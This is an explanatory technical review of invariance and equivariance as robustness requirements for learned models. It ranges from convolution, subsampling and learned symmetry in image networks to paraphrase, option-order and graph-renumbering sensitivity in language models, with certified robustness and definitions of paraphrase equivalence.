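# Invariance and Equivariance as Robustness Requirements for Learned Models

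## What invariance and equivariance require of a model

Invariance and equivariance are requirements on how a model's output responds when its input changes. A model is invariant to a change if its output stays the same, and equivariant if its output changes in a way fixed in advance. Both notions come from the mathematics of symmetry. Designers of image-recognition networks have long relied on them, and researchers now require them of language models too, because a language model can give different answers to the same question when it is reworded. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a study of models that read medical images, gives the example of a model that might answer "No" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Yes" to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" about the same chest X-ray. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, so the two questions mean the same thing.

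If a system is sensitive to wording, two clinicians may phrase the same question differently and get opposite answers, and then neither has grounds to rely on it. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) add a concern about fairness in *Same Question, Different Answers*. People's phrasing varies with their dialect, background and command of the language, so such a system may serve some of them worse than others.

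Invariance to paraphrase matters in testing because a benchmark usually includes each question in only one wording, chosen by its author, and a total score can hide changes on individual questions. *SecJev* (2026), a study of models that make security decisions, compared 1,400 questions with paraphrases of them. One model's total number of correct answers fell by one, but its accuracy fell from 95% to 89% on one task and rose from 88% to 95% on another.

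An attacker needs only one wording that changes a model's answer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) instructs a paraphrasing model to make a question harder while keeping its exact meaning, and suggests double negatives, nested clauses and archaic phrasing. These instructions are meant to improve factual consistency, but an attacker could use them just as well to search for such a wording.

### Models, prompts and decoding

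A model here is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). An image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a label. A language model takes a text, the prompt x, and assigns a probability p(y | x) to every text y that could follow it. It computes that probability one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Decoding is the step that picks a continuation. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so a given prompt always yields the same answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws something other than the most probable token. With greedy decoding and a rule for extracting an answer such as "Paris" or "A" from the text, a language model is an ordinary function and f(x) is its answer. With sampling, the answer varies from run to run, so we compare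 the whole distribution of answers across prompts.

These probabilities belong to strings of tokens. "Pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung" are different strings, and the definition of a language model does not require it to treat them alike. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* that the wording of answers matters in the same way. Multiple-choice benchmarks commonly score each option by log P(answer | question), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the option's exact words. A model trained on more Brazilian than European Portuguese may give *ônibus* a higher probability than *autocarro* for "bus", regardless of what it has learned about buses. To measure the effect, they trained separate models on an English text collection and on its Spanish translation. Standard scoring showed a gap of more than two points between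 models trained on the same facts. Scoring each option by the most probable of several paraphrases reduced the gap to less than one point.

### Transformations, groups and orbits

A transformation g is a rule that turns an input x into another input, written g·x. For example, let x be the question "Which city is the capital of France?" with the options A Paris, B Rome, C Madrid and D Lisbon, and let s be the transformation that swaps the cities under A and C. Then s·x is the same question with the options A Madrid, B Rome, C Paris and D Lisbon.

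Some sets of transformations have a structure that makes requirements about them easy to state. A set G is a group if it meets four conditions, which *Approximately Equivariant Neural Processes* (2024) sets out in formulas:

- Chaining two members g and h gives another member, gh.
- Brackets make no difference in a longer chain: (gh)k = g(hk).
- One member, e, does nothing: eg = ge = g.
- Every member g has an inverse g⁻¹ in the set, which undoes it: g⁻¹g = gg⁻¹ = e.

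A group action defines how each member of the group transforms an input x. It must satisfy e·x = x, where e is the identity, and g·(h·x) = (gh)·x, which means that applying h to a prompt and then g has the same effect as applying gh.

The swap s and the do-nothing rule e form a group of two, because swapping twice restores the original list. All the reorderings of four options form a larger group, with 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 members. In this group, the order of the steps can change the result. Swapping A with C and then A with B puts Rome at the top, while swapping A with B and then A with C puts Madrid there.

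The orbit of x is the set of all versions that the group can produce from it. Under the group of two, the Paris question has an orbit of two prompts; under the full group, it has an orbit of 24. Because every member of a group has an inverse, each prompt lies in exactly one orbit, which gives "the same question in another form" a precise meaning. Paraphrases do not have this structure, since nobody can list them all and a chain of small rewordings can change the original meaning.

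### The two requirements

A model f is invariant under G if, for every g in G and every input x,

f(g·x) = f(x).

In words: whichever transformation from G changes the input, the output is the same as before. The model gives one output per orbit. It is equivariant under G if

f(g·x) = g'·f(x),

where g' is the transformation of outputs that matches g. In words, transforming the input and then running the model gives the same result as running the model and then transforming its output. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, who built image networks that satisfy this equation for rotations and reflections, require also that the transformations chain in the same way on both sides, so that (gh)' = g'h'. Invariance is the special case in which g' does nothing, whatever g is. Then g'·f(x) is simply f(x), and the equation for equivariance turns into the equation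 for invariance.

Whether a model should be invariant or equivariant depends on its output. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of symmetry in neural networks, contrasts two tasks in computer vision. If a cat in a photograph moves to the left, a network that decides whether the photograph contains a cat should give the same answer, while a network that marks the cat's pixels should move its marking to the left as well.

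The Paris question requires both invariance and equivariance. If a model answers A to the original prompt x, it should answer C to s·x, because the swap moves Paris from A to C. The matching transformation s' therefore exchanges the letters A and C and leaves B and D unchanged, so a model that mistakenly picks Rome should answer B both times. The same behaviour is equivariant when described by letter and invariant when described by city, since the model that picks Paris before the swap also picks it afterward.

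The same requirement applies to probabilities. If the model gives 90% to A, 5% to B, 3% to C and 2% to D on the original prompt, then after the swap it should give 90% to C and 3% to A, with B and D unchanged. This is stricter than requiring the same top answer. A model whose probability for Paris falls from 90% to 60% still outputs Paris under greedy decoding, even though its distribution has changed.

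A tester who wrongly required the letter to stay the same when the options are reordered would approve a model that always prints A, even though it names Paris under one order and Madrid under the other. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) measured the effect of this mistake in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, using 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark. They asked a model each question with the options in 16 different orders and took a majority vote. The vote was right on 94.6% of questions when they translated each letter back to the original order before counting, but on only 24.4% when they counted the raw letters, which is about what guessing achieves with four options.

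Equivariance also keeps information that invariance discards. Cohen and Welling observe that a network cannot determine whether the parts of an image are in the right arrangement if its internal features are invariant to position. Likewise, a language model that discarded the order of multiple-choice options could still output the correct answer, such as "Paris", but not the letter of that option.

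Equivariance also occurs in ordinary language. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) includes negation among its transformations. Given that it is raining and that rain makes the ground wet, the correct answer to "Is the ground wet?" is yes, and the correct answer to "Is the ground not wet?" is no. Here g inserts a negation, and g' swaps yes and no but leaves "Cannot be determined" unchanged. A model that answered yes to both questions would be invariant when it should be equivariant.

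### An invariant task and an invariant model

Saying that a model should be invariant rests on a claim about the task, which is separate from any claim about the model. Let y*(x) be the correct answer to x. The task is invariant under G if y*(g·x) = y*(x) for every g in G and every x. For example, naming the capital of France from a list of options is invariant under reordering the list, because the answer is Paris in any order. The model is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x), and only running it can show whether that holds. Task invariance is the reason to want an invariant model, but it does not make the model invariant.

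Someone also has to decide, for each task, whether it is invariant to a given transformation. *Geometric Deep Learning* uses reflection as an example. A mirrored tissue slide can count as the same slide, because a technician may lay the sample under the microscope either way up, but a mirrored road sign may mean something else.

Separating the task from the model shows that accuracy and invariance are different properties. The table lists some ways a model could answer the Paris question before and after the swap.

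| Letter for x | Letter for s·x | Cities named | Same city? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | Paris, Paris | yes | both times |
| B | B | Rome, Rome | yes | never |
| A | A | Paris, Madrid | no | before the swap only |
| B | A | Rome, Madrid | no | never |

On a benchmark that contains only x, the model that always says A and the model that follows Paris to its new letter both get full marks. Gu and Chen found the same thing on a larger scale. They generated 350 logic questions from templates, with four reformulations of each. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3%. Logical rewrites caused most of the errors, while turning a sentence into the passive voice did little harm (98.7%). The result shows how far consistency can fall below accuracy, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens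 in everyday use.

In practice, models can also be invariant without being accurate. Tahmasebi and Weber asked models whether small networks of nodes and links contained a closed loop. Every model they tested was biased towards "yes" on networks without one, and the bias persisted however they numbered the nodes or ordered the links. In a more serious form of the same fault, some models keep an answer even when the evidence for it is gone.

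When a task is invariant, a model's accuracy limits how much its answers can vary, because a model that is right on every version of a question gives the same answer each time. Suppose a tester puts each four-option question in four orders and counts it as flipped unless all four answers name the same option. A flipped question contains at least one wrong answer, so if the share of right answers across all orders is a, at most 4(1 − a) of the questions can flip. At 95% accuracy that limit is 20%, and at 75% it reaches 100%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of option bias, reports a ceiling with the same 75% threshold. Even where accuracy was too low for the ceiling to restrict flips, the study's flip rates tended to fall as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.88.

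### Small perturbations and repeated runs

Much research on robustness concerns small numerical perturbations. For an image x and any noise δ below some size ε, the model should give x + δ the same label as x. The requirements above depend on how a change affects meaning rather than on its size, and a small change can affect meaning more than a large one. Inserting "not" is a tiny edit that should reverse a yes-or-no answer, while replacing "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung" changes the key term entirely and should leave the answer unchanged.

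There is a mathematical difference as well. As *Geometric Deep Learning* explains, small deformations chain into large ones, so they do not form a group. A model that had to ignore every small change at every input would also have to ignore long chains of small changes, and those can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. The survey's solution is to replace the exact equation with a bound,

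‖f(τ·x) − f(x)‖ ≤ C · c(τ) · ‖x‖,

where τ is a deformation, C is a constant and c(τ) measures how far τ lies from the nearest exact symmetry. In words, the output may move a little when the deformation is slight. For a true member of the group c(τ) is zero, and the bound becomes ordinary invariance.

Invariance is also different from giving the same answer on repeated runs. Greedy decoding makes any model's answers repeatable, but the model may still choose a different answer when A and C are swapped. Conversely, a model under sampling is invariant if its distribution of answers is the same for both prompts, even if it names Paris on one run and Rome on the next. This random variation can be large. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined two language models that grade other models' answers and found that, at temperature 1, about one verdict in seven would change on a second run of the same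 prompt.

A tester who draws one random answer per wording will therefore mistake some of this noise for sensitivity to wording. Faghih and colleagues avoid the problem by using deterministic decoding throughout. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) keeps the question fixed, changes the documents behind a question-answering system, and runs each condition twice. It counts a stable flip only if the two runs within each condition agree and no answer from one condition matches any answer from the other. The same rule would work equally well for rewordings.

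Repeating one prompt doesn't show how a model answers the other prompts in that prompt's orbit. Sadanandan and Behzadan make this point about CheXOne, a chest X-ray model. Its developers had reported high agreement among repeated samples, but when Sadanandan and Behzadan reworded the questions, 10% to 15% of the paraphrases changed its answer, depending on which of three collections of X-rays they used.

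## Transformations that can be specified exactly

When a formula describes a transformation exactly, a designer can build the requirement into the model instead of relying on training to produce it. The oldest example is image networks, many of which are based on convolution. When the image shifts, the output of a convolution shifts by the same amount.

### Why convolution commutes with shifts

A convolution slides a small pattern of weights, the filter, across an image and records at each position how well the two match. In one dimension, let x(i) be the brightness at position i and let w be the filter. The output at position p is

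(x ⋆ w)(p) = Σᵢ x(i) w(i − p).

Shifting the image t places to the right gives t·x, whose value at i is the old value at i − t. Putting that into the formula gives

((t·x) ⋆ w)(p) = Σᵢ x(i − t) w(i − p) = Σⱼ x(j) w(j − (p − t)) = (x ⋆ w)(p − t).

The middle step only renames i − t as j. The result is the original output, moved t places to the right. So the convolution is equivariant, with the same shift applied to the output as to the input. The proof depends on using the same weights at every position.

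Between convolutions, a network applies a simple function to each value separately, such as replacing negative values with zero. This step also treats every position alike, so the whole stack stays equivariant. If the last step adds up the values at all positions, their location no longer matters and the output is invariant. Azulay and Weiss (2018) point out in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that such a network is invariant for every image, including images unlike any in its training data.

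Rotations need more work. A filter that matches vertical edges stops matching them when the image makes a quarter-turn. Cohen and Welling show that convolving a rotated image gives the same result as convolving the original with the filter turned the other way and then rotating the output. One filter is therefore not enough, but four turned copies of it are, because a quarter-turn of the image passes each copy's response on to the next copy. Their general formula is

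(x ⋆ w)(g) = Σ_y x(y) w(g⁻¹y),

where y runs over the pixels and g over every combination of a shift and a quarter-turn. In ordinary convolution g is only a shift by p, and g⁻¹y is y − p. The new output has four values at each position, one per orientation of the filter. Renaming the summed variable as before proves that the operation is equivariant to the whole group.

Cohen and Welling tested the idea on randomly rotated handwritten digits. A conventional network misclassified 5.03% of them, while a network with equivariance to quarter-turns built in and about as many parameters misclassified 2.28%. A third version misclassified 3.21% because it discarded the orientation after every layer, which made its internal features invariant too early. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, building in quarter-turns and reflections lowered one network's error from 9.45%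 to 6.46%, even though the photographed objects are usually upright. The improvement was smaller, from 5.61% to 4.94%, when both networks also trained on flipped and slightly shifted copies of the photographs (data augmentation).

The guarantee extends only to the group the designer chose. A network built for quarter-turns has no guarantee for a turn of 45 degrees.

### How subsampling breaks the guarantee

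To save computation, most convolutional networks shrink the image as it passes through them, for instance by keeping every second value. This step, called subsampling, invalidates the proof. Keeping every second entry of 1,0,1,0 gives 1,1. Shifting the signal by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front, produces 0,1,0,1, which subsamples to 0,0. Adding up the values at the end doesn't restore invariance, since the total is 2 for the original signal and 0 for the shifted one.

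*Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) gives a condition that explains why no later layer can repair this. A transformation of the input has a counterpart at a layer's output only if inputs that the layer maps to the same output still share an output after the transformation. Subsampling maps both 1,0,1,0 and 1,1,1,1 to 1,1. After the shift, the first input gives 0,0 and the second still gives 1,1, so no rule can determine the shifted output from 1,1 alone.

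After one halving, the subsampled network is still equivariant to shifts by an even number of places, which Cohen and Welling describe as equivariance to a smaller group inside the original one. Each further halving doubles the smallest shift that the network can handle exactly. InceptionResNetV2, a widely used network, shrinks images by a factor of about 60 in each direction, so Azulay and Weiss calculated that it should be exactly invariant to only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

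They also tested six trained networks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard image collection of the time, changing each photograph's position or size by a single pixel. People could not see the difference, and the researchers did not search for changes that would fool the networks, as an attacker would. When the photographs were crops like those used in training, the networks' top prediction changed about 5% to 14% of the time. When the researchers shrank each photograph and placed it on a black background, the top prediction changed nearly 30% of the time for some networks.

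Many networks shrink an image by keeping the largest value in each pair of neighbours. This turns 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 into 0,1,0,1, but turns the same signal shifted by one place into 1,1,1,1. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) proposed blurring before discarding values, a remedy from signal processing. The two results then become 0.5,1,0.5,1 and 0.75,0.75,0.75,0.75, which are closer but still different. In ResNet50, a standard network, the strongest blur raised the share of images given the same label under two different shifts by 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the network's depth raised it by only 0.6. Blurring also raised accuracy by up to 0.9 points.

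When Azulay and Weiss tested the blurred networks on small photographs against a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time. They traced the remaining failures to the nonlinear functions between convolutions. In their example, blurring and subsampling a single bright point gives 0,4,4,0, or 1,6,1,0 if the point is first shifted by one place. Both sum to 8, so a final sum would be invariant. But if the next layer sets every value of 5 or less to zero, the totals become 0 and 6. Exact invariance required removing subsampling altogether. On CIFAR-10, this made a network perfectly invariant to shifts with about the same accuracy, but the extra computation makes it impractical for large images.

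### Symmetry learned from data

The networks in these tests had also been trained on random crops, which gave them another reason to be invariant, since an image and the same image shifted by one pixel were equally likely to appear in training. Azulay and Weiss found that this taught invariance only for images like those in the training set, where photographers tend to put a dog's face, for example, in the middle of the frame at a typical size. One-pixel shifts almost never changed the answer for photographs that resembled the training set, but they changed it nearly 30% of the time for unusual ones. A network can reach zero training error by being invariant only on familiar images, and the training objective doesn't reward invariance on other images.

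Later work gave a more favourable picture of learned symmetry. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured hundreds of trained image models. Let gₜ shift an image by t pixels, where t can be a fraction, and let gₜ' be the matching shift of the output. Their measure starts from the derivative

Lf(x) = d/dt [ (gₜ')⁻¹ · f(gₜ·x) ] at t = 0.

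The derivative measures how fast the model's output moves away from the original output when the image is shifted very slightly and the shift is then undone in the output. It is zero for an equivariant model. The local equivariance error is the squared size of this derivative, divided by the number of outputs and averaged over images. Shifts of a fraction of a pixel matter because tests with whole-pixel shifts miss some of the errors that arise inside the network. The derivative also splits into contributions from each layer, so Gruver and colleagues could trace much of the error in convolutional networks to subsampling and to the functions between convolutions.

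Larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture. Some vision transformers, which do not have shift equivariance built in, were more equivariant after training than convolutional networks. But the measure averages over very small shifts, so a low value does not rule out abrupt changes on a few unusual images, which is where Azulay and Weiss found them.

### Whether built-in symmetry still pays

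If large models can learn symmetry from data, building it into them may be wasted effort. Some prominent developers have drawn that conclusion. AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, dropped AlphaFold 2's equivariant design and relied on data augmentation instead.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested the question on simulated collisions between rigid objects. From the objects' positions at two moments, a model had to predict their positions at the next. Moving, rotating or reflecting the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, should transform the prediction in the same way. They compared a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with a transformer that has these symmetries built in. The training budgets ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Writing C for the budget, the best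 achievable error followed

1.03 / C^0.268 for the standard model and 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

The equivariant model's error was about half the standard model's across the range. The two exponents were too close to distinguish in the experiment, so there was no clear sign that more computation would close the gap.

Augmentation closed the gap between the plain transformer and the equivariant model when data were scarce. At a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ operations, Brehmer and colleagues varied the amount of distinct training data from 2 million to 200 billion tokens, where each token was one face of an object's surface. The equivariant model's lead over a plain transformer trained without augmentation grew as the data shrank. But when training repeated the data thousands of times, a plain transformer trained on transformed copies matched the equivariant model. When there was enough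 data for each example to appear only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model kept its lead.

This is good evidence for building in a symmetry of physical space, within limits that Brehmer and colleagues state. They studied one task, and their largest compute budget was about a millionth of that used for the largest language models of the time. Comparing models by operation count also favors the equivariant design, which is harder to run efficiently on real hardware. Both of their models treated the pieces of the scene as an unordered set, so the comparison does not show how hard it would be for a model to learn that order is irrelevant, which is the symmetry that matters most for text.

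Transformers learn some symmetries more easily than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer of about 51,000 parameters to classify objects described by points in space, and varied the number of transformed copies of each object in the training data. One dataset contained five shapes, including a sphere, a torus and a pair of linked tori, that stay in the same category even when stretched or sheared. The transformer needed only a few copies of each object to become nearly invariant to transformations that preserve angles, such as rotations, shifts and changes of scale. For transformations that distort angles, it needed many more copies and still did worse.

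Santos-Escriche and colleagues then tested rotations, shifts and changes of scale larger than any in training. For rotations, they trained the model on angles below 90 degrees and tested it on angles of 90 to 180 degrees. Much of the learned invariance carried over, with shifts the hardest case. This result is compatible with Azulay and Weiss's because they tested a different kind of generalization, applying tiny transformations to unfamiliar images rather than larger ones to familiar kinds of object.

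Inside the trained transformers, they found simple mechanisms that would explain the result. A transformer computes how much each point should draw on every other point by multiplying their coordinates, and rotation leaves these products unchanged if the learned weights treat all directions alike. For shifts, the network tended to subtract one point from the rest, which cancels the shift: (xⱼ + t) − (x₁ + t) = xⱼ − x₁. When they removed the connections that make this subtraction possible, the network could no longer be both accurate and invariant to shifts.

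Combined transformations were harder to learn than single ones. This could not happen with exact invariance, because if f is invariant to every shift t and every rotation r, then f(t·(r·x)) = f(r·x) = f(x). But a trained model is only approximately invariant, and small errors from the shift and the rotation can add up.

### Exact transformations of text

Some changes to a text can be specified as exactly as a quarter-turn of an image. For example, the options of a multiple-choice question can be reordered, provided that no option refers to others by position, as "both of the above" does.

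Renaming a program's variables is another transformation that can be specified exactly. Replacing "prices" with "v" throughout a function does not change what the function computes, as long as the function does not already use "v" for something else. A model that predicts the program's output should therefore give the same answer after the renaming, while a model that writes the next line should switch to the new name. Miceli Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) tested a demanding version of this in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*. They began Python programs with a line that swapped the meanings of two built-in functions, such as `print` and `len`, so that correct code after that line had to use each name in its new sense. Language models failed to make the swap, and some became more confident in the wrong code as they grew larger.

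A third exact transformation is renumbering the nodes of a graph, a network of points joined by links. A prompt can describe a graph as a list of pairs, so that (0,1), (1,2) links node 1 to nodes 0 and 2. Exchanging the labels 0 and 2 gives (2,1), (1,0), which describes the same graph. A graph with 20 nodes has about 2 × 10¹⁸ numberings, all with the same number of links. Tahmasebi and Weber gave language models 16 versions of each graph, with the nodes renumbered and the list of links reordered at random. They recorded how often the answer changed at least once under greedy decoding. If the question named a node, they changed its label to match.

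| Model | Nodes per graph | How many links? | Are these two nodes linked? | How many links does this node have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 | 94% | 75% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 100% | 57% | 87% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 79% | 67% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16 | 52% | 17% | 73% |

These are small open models, and a graph counts as changed if the answer differs on even one of its 16 versions. Even so, the rates are high for a change that is irrelevant to the question. They also rise with the size of the graph. When Qwen2.5-7B counted links, its answer changed for 12% of graphs with 8 nodes and 94% of graphs with 24. It was right about 38% of the time on a random version of a 24-node graph, but it got all 16 versions right for only 6% of those graphs.

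Order effects were much smaller on easier tasks. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B answered 91.8% of questions correctly with the options in their original order. Combining its answers over 16 orders was 2.6 points more accurate than combining 16 answers to the original order, so order did affect its answers. In a task that asked whether a film review was positive, reordering the worked examples in the prompt changed 6% to 8% of answers.

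As with images, training on transformed examples can help. Tahmasebi and Weber trained a very small transformer from scratch to count the links in graphs that were always listed in one standard format. It was perfectly accurate on that format and 85% accurate on random rewritings. The same network became invariant when trained on random rewritings.

### Making a transformer independent of option order

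The basic operation of a transformer does not depend on order at all. In this operation, attention, each token collects information from other tokens as a weighted sum,

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the information that token j offers and the weight aᵢⱼ measures its relevance to token i. A sum is the same in any order. Language models are sensitive to order because their designers add two things: a position number for each token, and a mask that lets each token draw only on earlier ones. Without them, a model could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

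Set-Based Prompting, a method introduced in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024), removes this information for one chosen part of a prompt and keeps it everywhere else. It changes no weights, so it works on a model that someone has already trained. Take the question about the capital of France, with Paris, Rome, Madrid and Lisbon as unlabelled options:

1. The user marks the four options as a set.
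2. A changed mask lets the tokens of each option draw on the question and on earlier tokens of the same option, but not on the other options.
3. Every option starts from the same position number. If the question takes up positions 1 to 10, then Paris starts at 11, and so do Rome, Madrid and Lisbon.
4. The text after the options continues from a number that does not depend on their order, such as the one after the longest option, and its tokens can draw on all four.

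Now suppose that Paris and Madrid swap places. The internal values for each option depend only on the question, the option itself and its position number, none of which has changed. At every layer, the tokens after the list therefore sum over exactly the same values, so the model assigns each answer the same probability as before. The options cannot be labelled A to D, because "A Paris" and "C Paris" are different texts. The model must instead answer with the name of the city.

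To guarantee order independence, the model must process each option without information from the others, so it does less computation with less information. An option such as "none of the above" has nothing to refer to until later tokens combine the options. Set-Based Prompting also gives the model an arrangement of masks and positions that it never encountered in training. Its developers expected a trained model to tolerate this with some loss of quality. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy, 2025) notes that the unfamiliar format can lower accuracy and describes further training on prompts in that format, using questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. It reports higher accuracy on MMLU and on two benchmarks kept out of training, with the model's general language ability intact.

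Order independence here is as exact and as narrow as the invariance of an image network without subsampling. The proof no longer applies if a user writes "What is France's capital?" instead of "Which city is the capital of France?", because the tokens of the question have changed.

### Certificates for listed substitutions

No known architecture builds in invariance to synonym substitution the way convolution builds in equivariance to shifts. But if each word in a text has a fixed list of permitted replacements, a proof can show, for one text at a time, that the model gives the same answer for every combination of replacements. Such a proof is called a certificate. Checking the combinations one by one is infeasible for all but the shortest texts. A 20-word text with five replacements for each word has 6²⁰ versions, or more than 10¹⁵.

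Calculating a bound avoids this problem. For example, a model might classify a film review by adding up a score for each word and labelling the review positive if the total is above zero. The review is "A moving film". "Moving" scores 2.0, and its listed replacements "touching" and "affecting" score 1.6 and 1.1. "Film" scores 0.1, and its replacements "movie" and "picture" score −0.2 and 0. "A" has no replacements and scores 0. The lowest possible total is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. Since this is above zero, that single addition proves that the model labels all nine versions positive.

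Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) applied this reasoning to neural networks in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Each word's list of substitutes gives a range for every number that represents the word. The method carries these ranges through the network layer by layer, assuming the worst case, to get a range for the final scores. If the correct label still scores highest at the unfavourable end, the prediction is certified against every substitution on the lists. In an ordinary network, the ranges soon become too wide to prove anything, so they trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow. On film reviews, their models were right 75% of the time when an adversary chose the worst substitutions from the lists, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training on randomly substituted examples.

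The ranges widen with each layer, which makes the method hard to use on large language models. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) avoided this problem in *SAFER* by treating the model as a black box. Their system creates many versions of a text by making random substitutions from the lists, runs the model on each version and returns the most common label. Two texts that differ only by listed substitutions share many of their random versions, which limits how far their vote shares can differ. If the winning label leads by more than that limit, no listed substitution can change the result. The certificate applies to the voting system, not to the underlying model alone. It also requires a fixed set of labels to vote on, so it does not apply directly to a model that writes free text.

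Both kinds of certificate depend on the quality of their lists. The proof for "A moving film" does not extend to "A poignant film", because "poignant" is not on the list, or to "This film moved me", which no word-for-word replacement can produce. A list can also allow replacements that change the meaning. "Picture" is a fair substitute for "film", but "a moving picture" is an old name for a film and no longer praises anything. If the proof is correct, the model will still classify it as a positive review, even though readers may not.

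## Defining equivalence for paraphrases

A list of permitted substitutions covers only the rewordings someone thought to include, but most people who want a model to ignore wording want it to give the same answer to all prompts with the same meaning. This requirement is harder to define than invariance to the order of options, because rewordings do not form a group.

### Why rewordings are not a group

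Every member of a group has an inverse, whereas many rewordings have none. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had language models reword a sentence and then reword each result, for 50 rounds. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B turned "We begin with a prologue", and later "The narrative begins with a prologue", into "The story commences with a prologue". No rule can undo this step, because either sentence could have produced the output. *Reluctant Paraphrase*, a paper on rewriting texts automatically, gives an example of a similar loss of information, in which a single sentence could replace originals about one attempt, seven attempts or many.

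A member of a group must also act on every input, which the rule "replace *bank* with *financial institute*" does not do. Wahle (2025) notes in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* that the replacement suits a sentence about depositing money but not one about a boat on a river bank. Restricting the rule to financial banks would help, but applying it would then require knowing what the sentence means.

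Petrache and Trivedi (2024) make a more general case against groups in *Generalized grammar rules and structure-based generalization beyond classical equivariance for lexical tasks*. One of their examples is a toy language in which "run left and walk" means turn left, run, walk, while "run left after walk" means walk, turn left, run. Replacing "and" with "after" changes one word of the command but reorders the whole output, and no word-by-word substitution in the output can match that. Petrache and Trivedi describe the pattern with rules that contain variables. If T translates commands into actions, then

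T(x₁ and x₂) = T(x₁) T(x₂), and T(x₁ after x₂) = T(x₂) T(x₁).

Such rules can be exact in a toy language, but in ordinary language they are mostly implicit and have many exceptions. Petrache and Trivedi therefore propose measuring how far a rule is from holding.

The most serious problem appears when rewordings are chained. Consider these four questions:

1. Is it safe to drink alcohol while taking this tablet?
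2. Is it safe to have a drink while taking this tablet?
3. Is it safe to drink something while taking this tablet?
4. Is it safe to wash this tablet down with a liquid?

"Having a drink" usually means alcohol, so question 2 is a fair rewording of question 1. It can also mean drinking anything, which gives question 3. "Taking this tablet" can mean being on a course of medicine or swallowing a pill, which gives question 4. For many medicines, the right answer is no to question 1 and yes to question 4.

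The missing inverses could be repaired if "means the same as" were an equivalence relation, which must be reflexive, symmetric and transitive (if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C). Texts would then fall into separate classes, one per meaning, and the ways of shuffling texts within their classes would form a group whose orbits are those classes. But the tablet questions show that everyday judgements of sameness are not transitive. A model exactly invariant to each step would satisfy f(x₁) = f(x₂) = f(x₃) = f(x₄), and so would give the same answer about alcohol as about water.

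Automatic rewriting can drift just as far. For *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B translate news articles into another language and back 100 times. One article reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After 10 rounds through Thai, a bus had to pay a $50,000 fine. After 50, the bus received $50,000 in compensation, and after 100 the compensation went to a small car. On the news articles, a factual accuracy score fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French.

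Repeated paraphrasing does not always cause drift. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models' paraphrases lost some similarity to the original text in the first round and little after that. In Geng and colleagues' example, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". But even if each version is equivalent to the one before it, the last may not be equivalent to the original, so it is safer to compare every new version with the original than with the previous version.

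### Relating inputs to outputs

If rewording is not a well-behaved transformation, the requirement can do without transformations. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose this in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, where "self-consistency" means agreement between a model's answers to related prompts. They use two relations. R says how the inputs x₁ and x₂ are related, S says how the outputs y₁ and y₂ should then be related, and the requirement is that R implies S. They score it as

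φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1,

where the bracket equals 1 if the implication is true and 0 if it is false. The score is −1 if R holds and S does not, and 0 in every other case. Two unrelated prompts score 0 whatever the model answers.

| Requirement | R(x₁, x₂) | S(y₁, y₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation g | x₂ = g·x₁ | y₂ = g'·y₁ |
| Paraphrase | x₁ and x₂ mean the same | y₁ and y₂ mean the same |
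| Contradiction | x₁ contradicts x₂ | y₁ contradicts y₂ |

The first row is the equation for equivariance, so the group version is a special case. In the last row, the inputs are statements that the model marks true or false. Pres and colleagues consider a model that has just learned a new fact and should reject every statement that contradicts it. For example, a model that marks "Paris is the capital of France" true should mark "Rome is the capital of France" false.

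The last row is too strict as a rule for all pairs of statements. "Rome is the capital of France" and "Madrid is the capital of France" contradict each other, but both are false, and a model should mark both false. The general rule must be that a model does not mark two contradictory statements true. Only a statement and its exact negation should always receive opposite answers.

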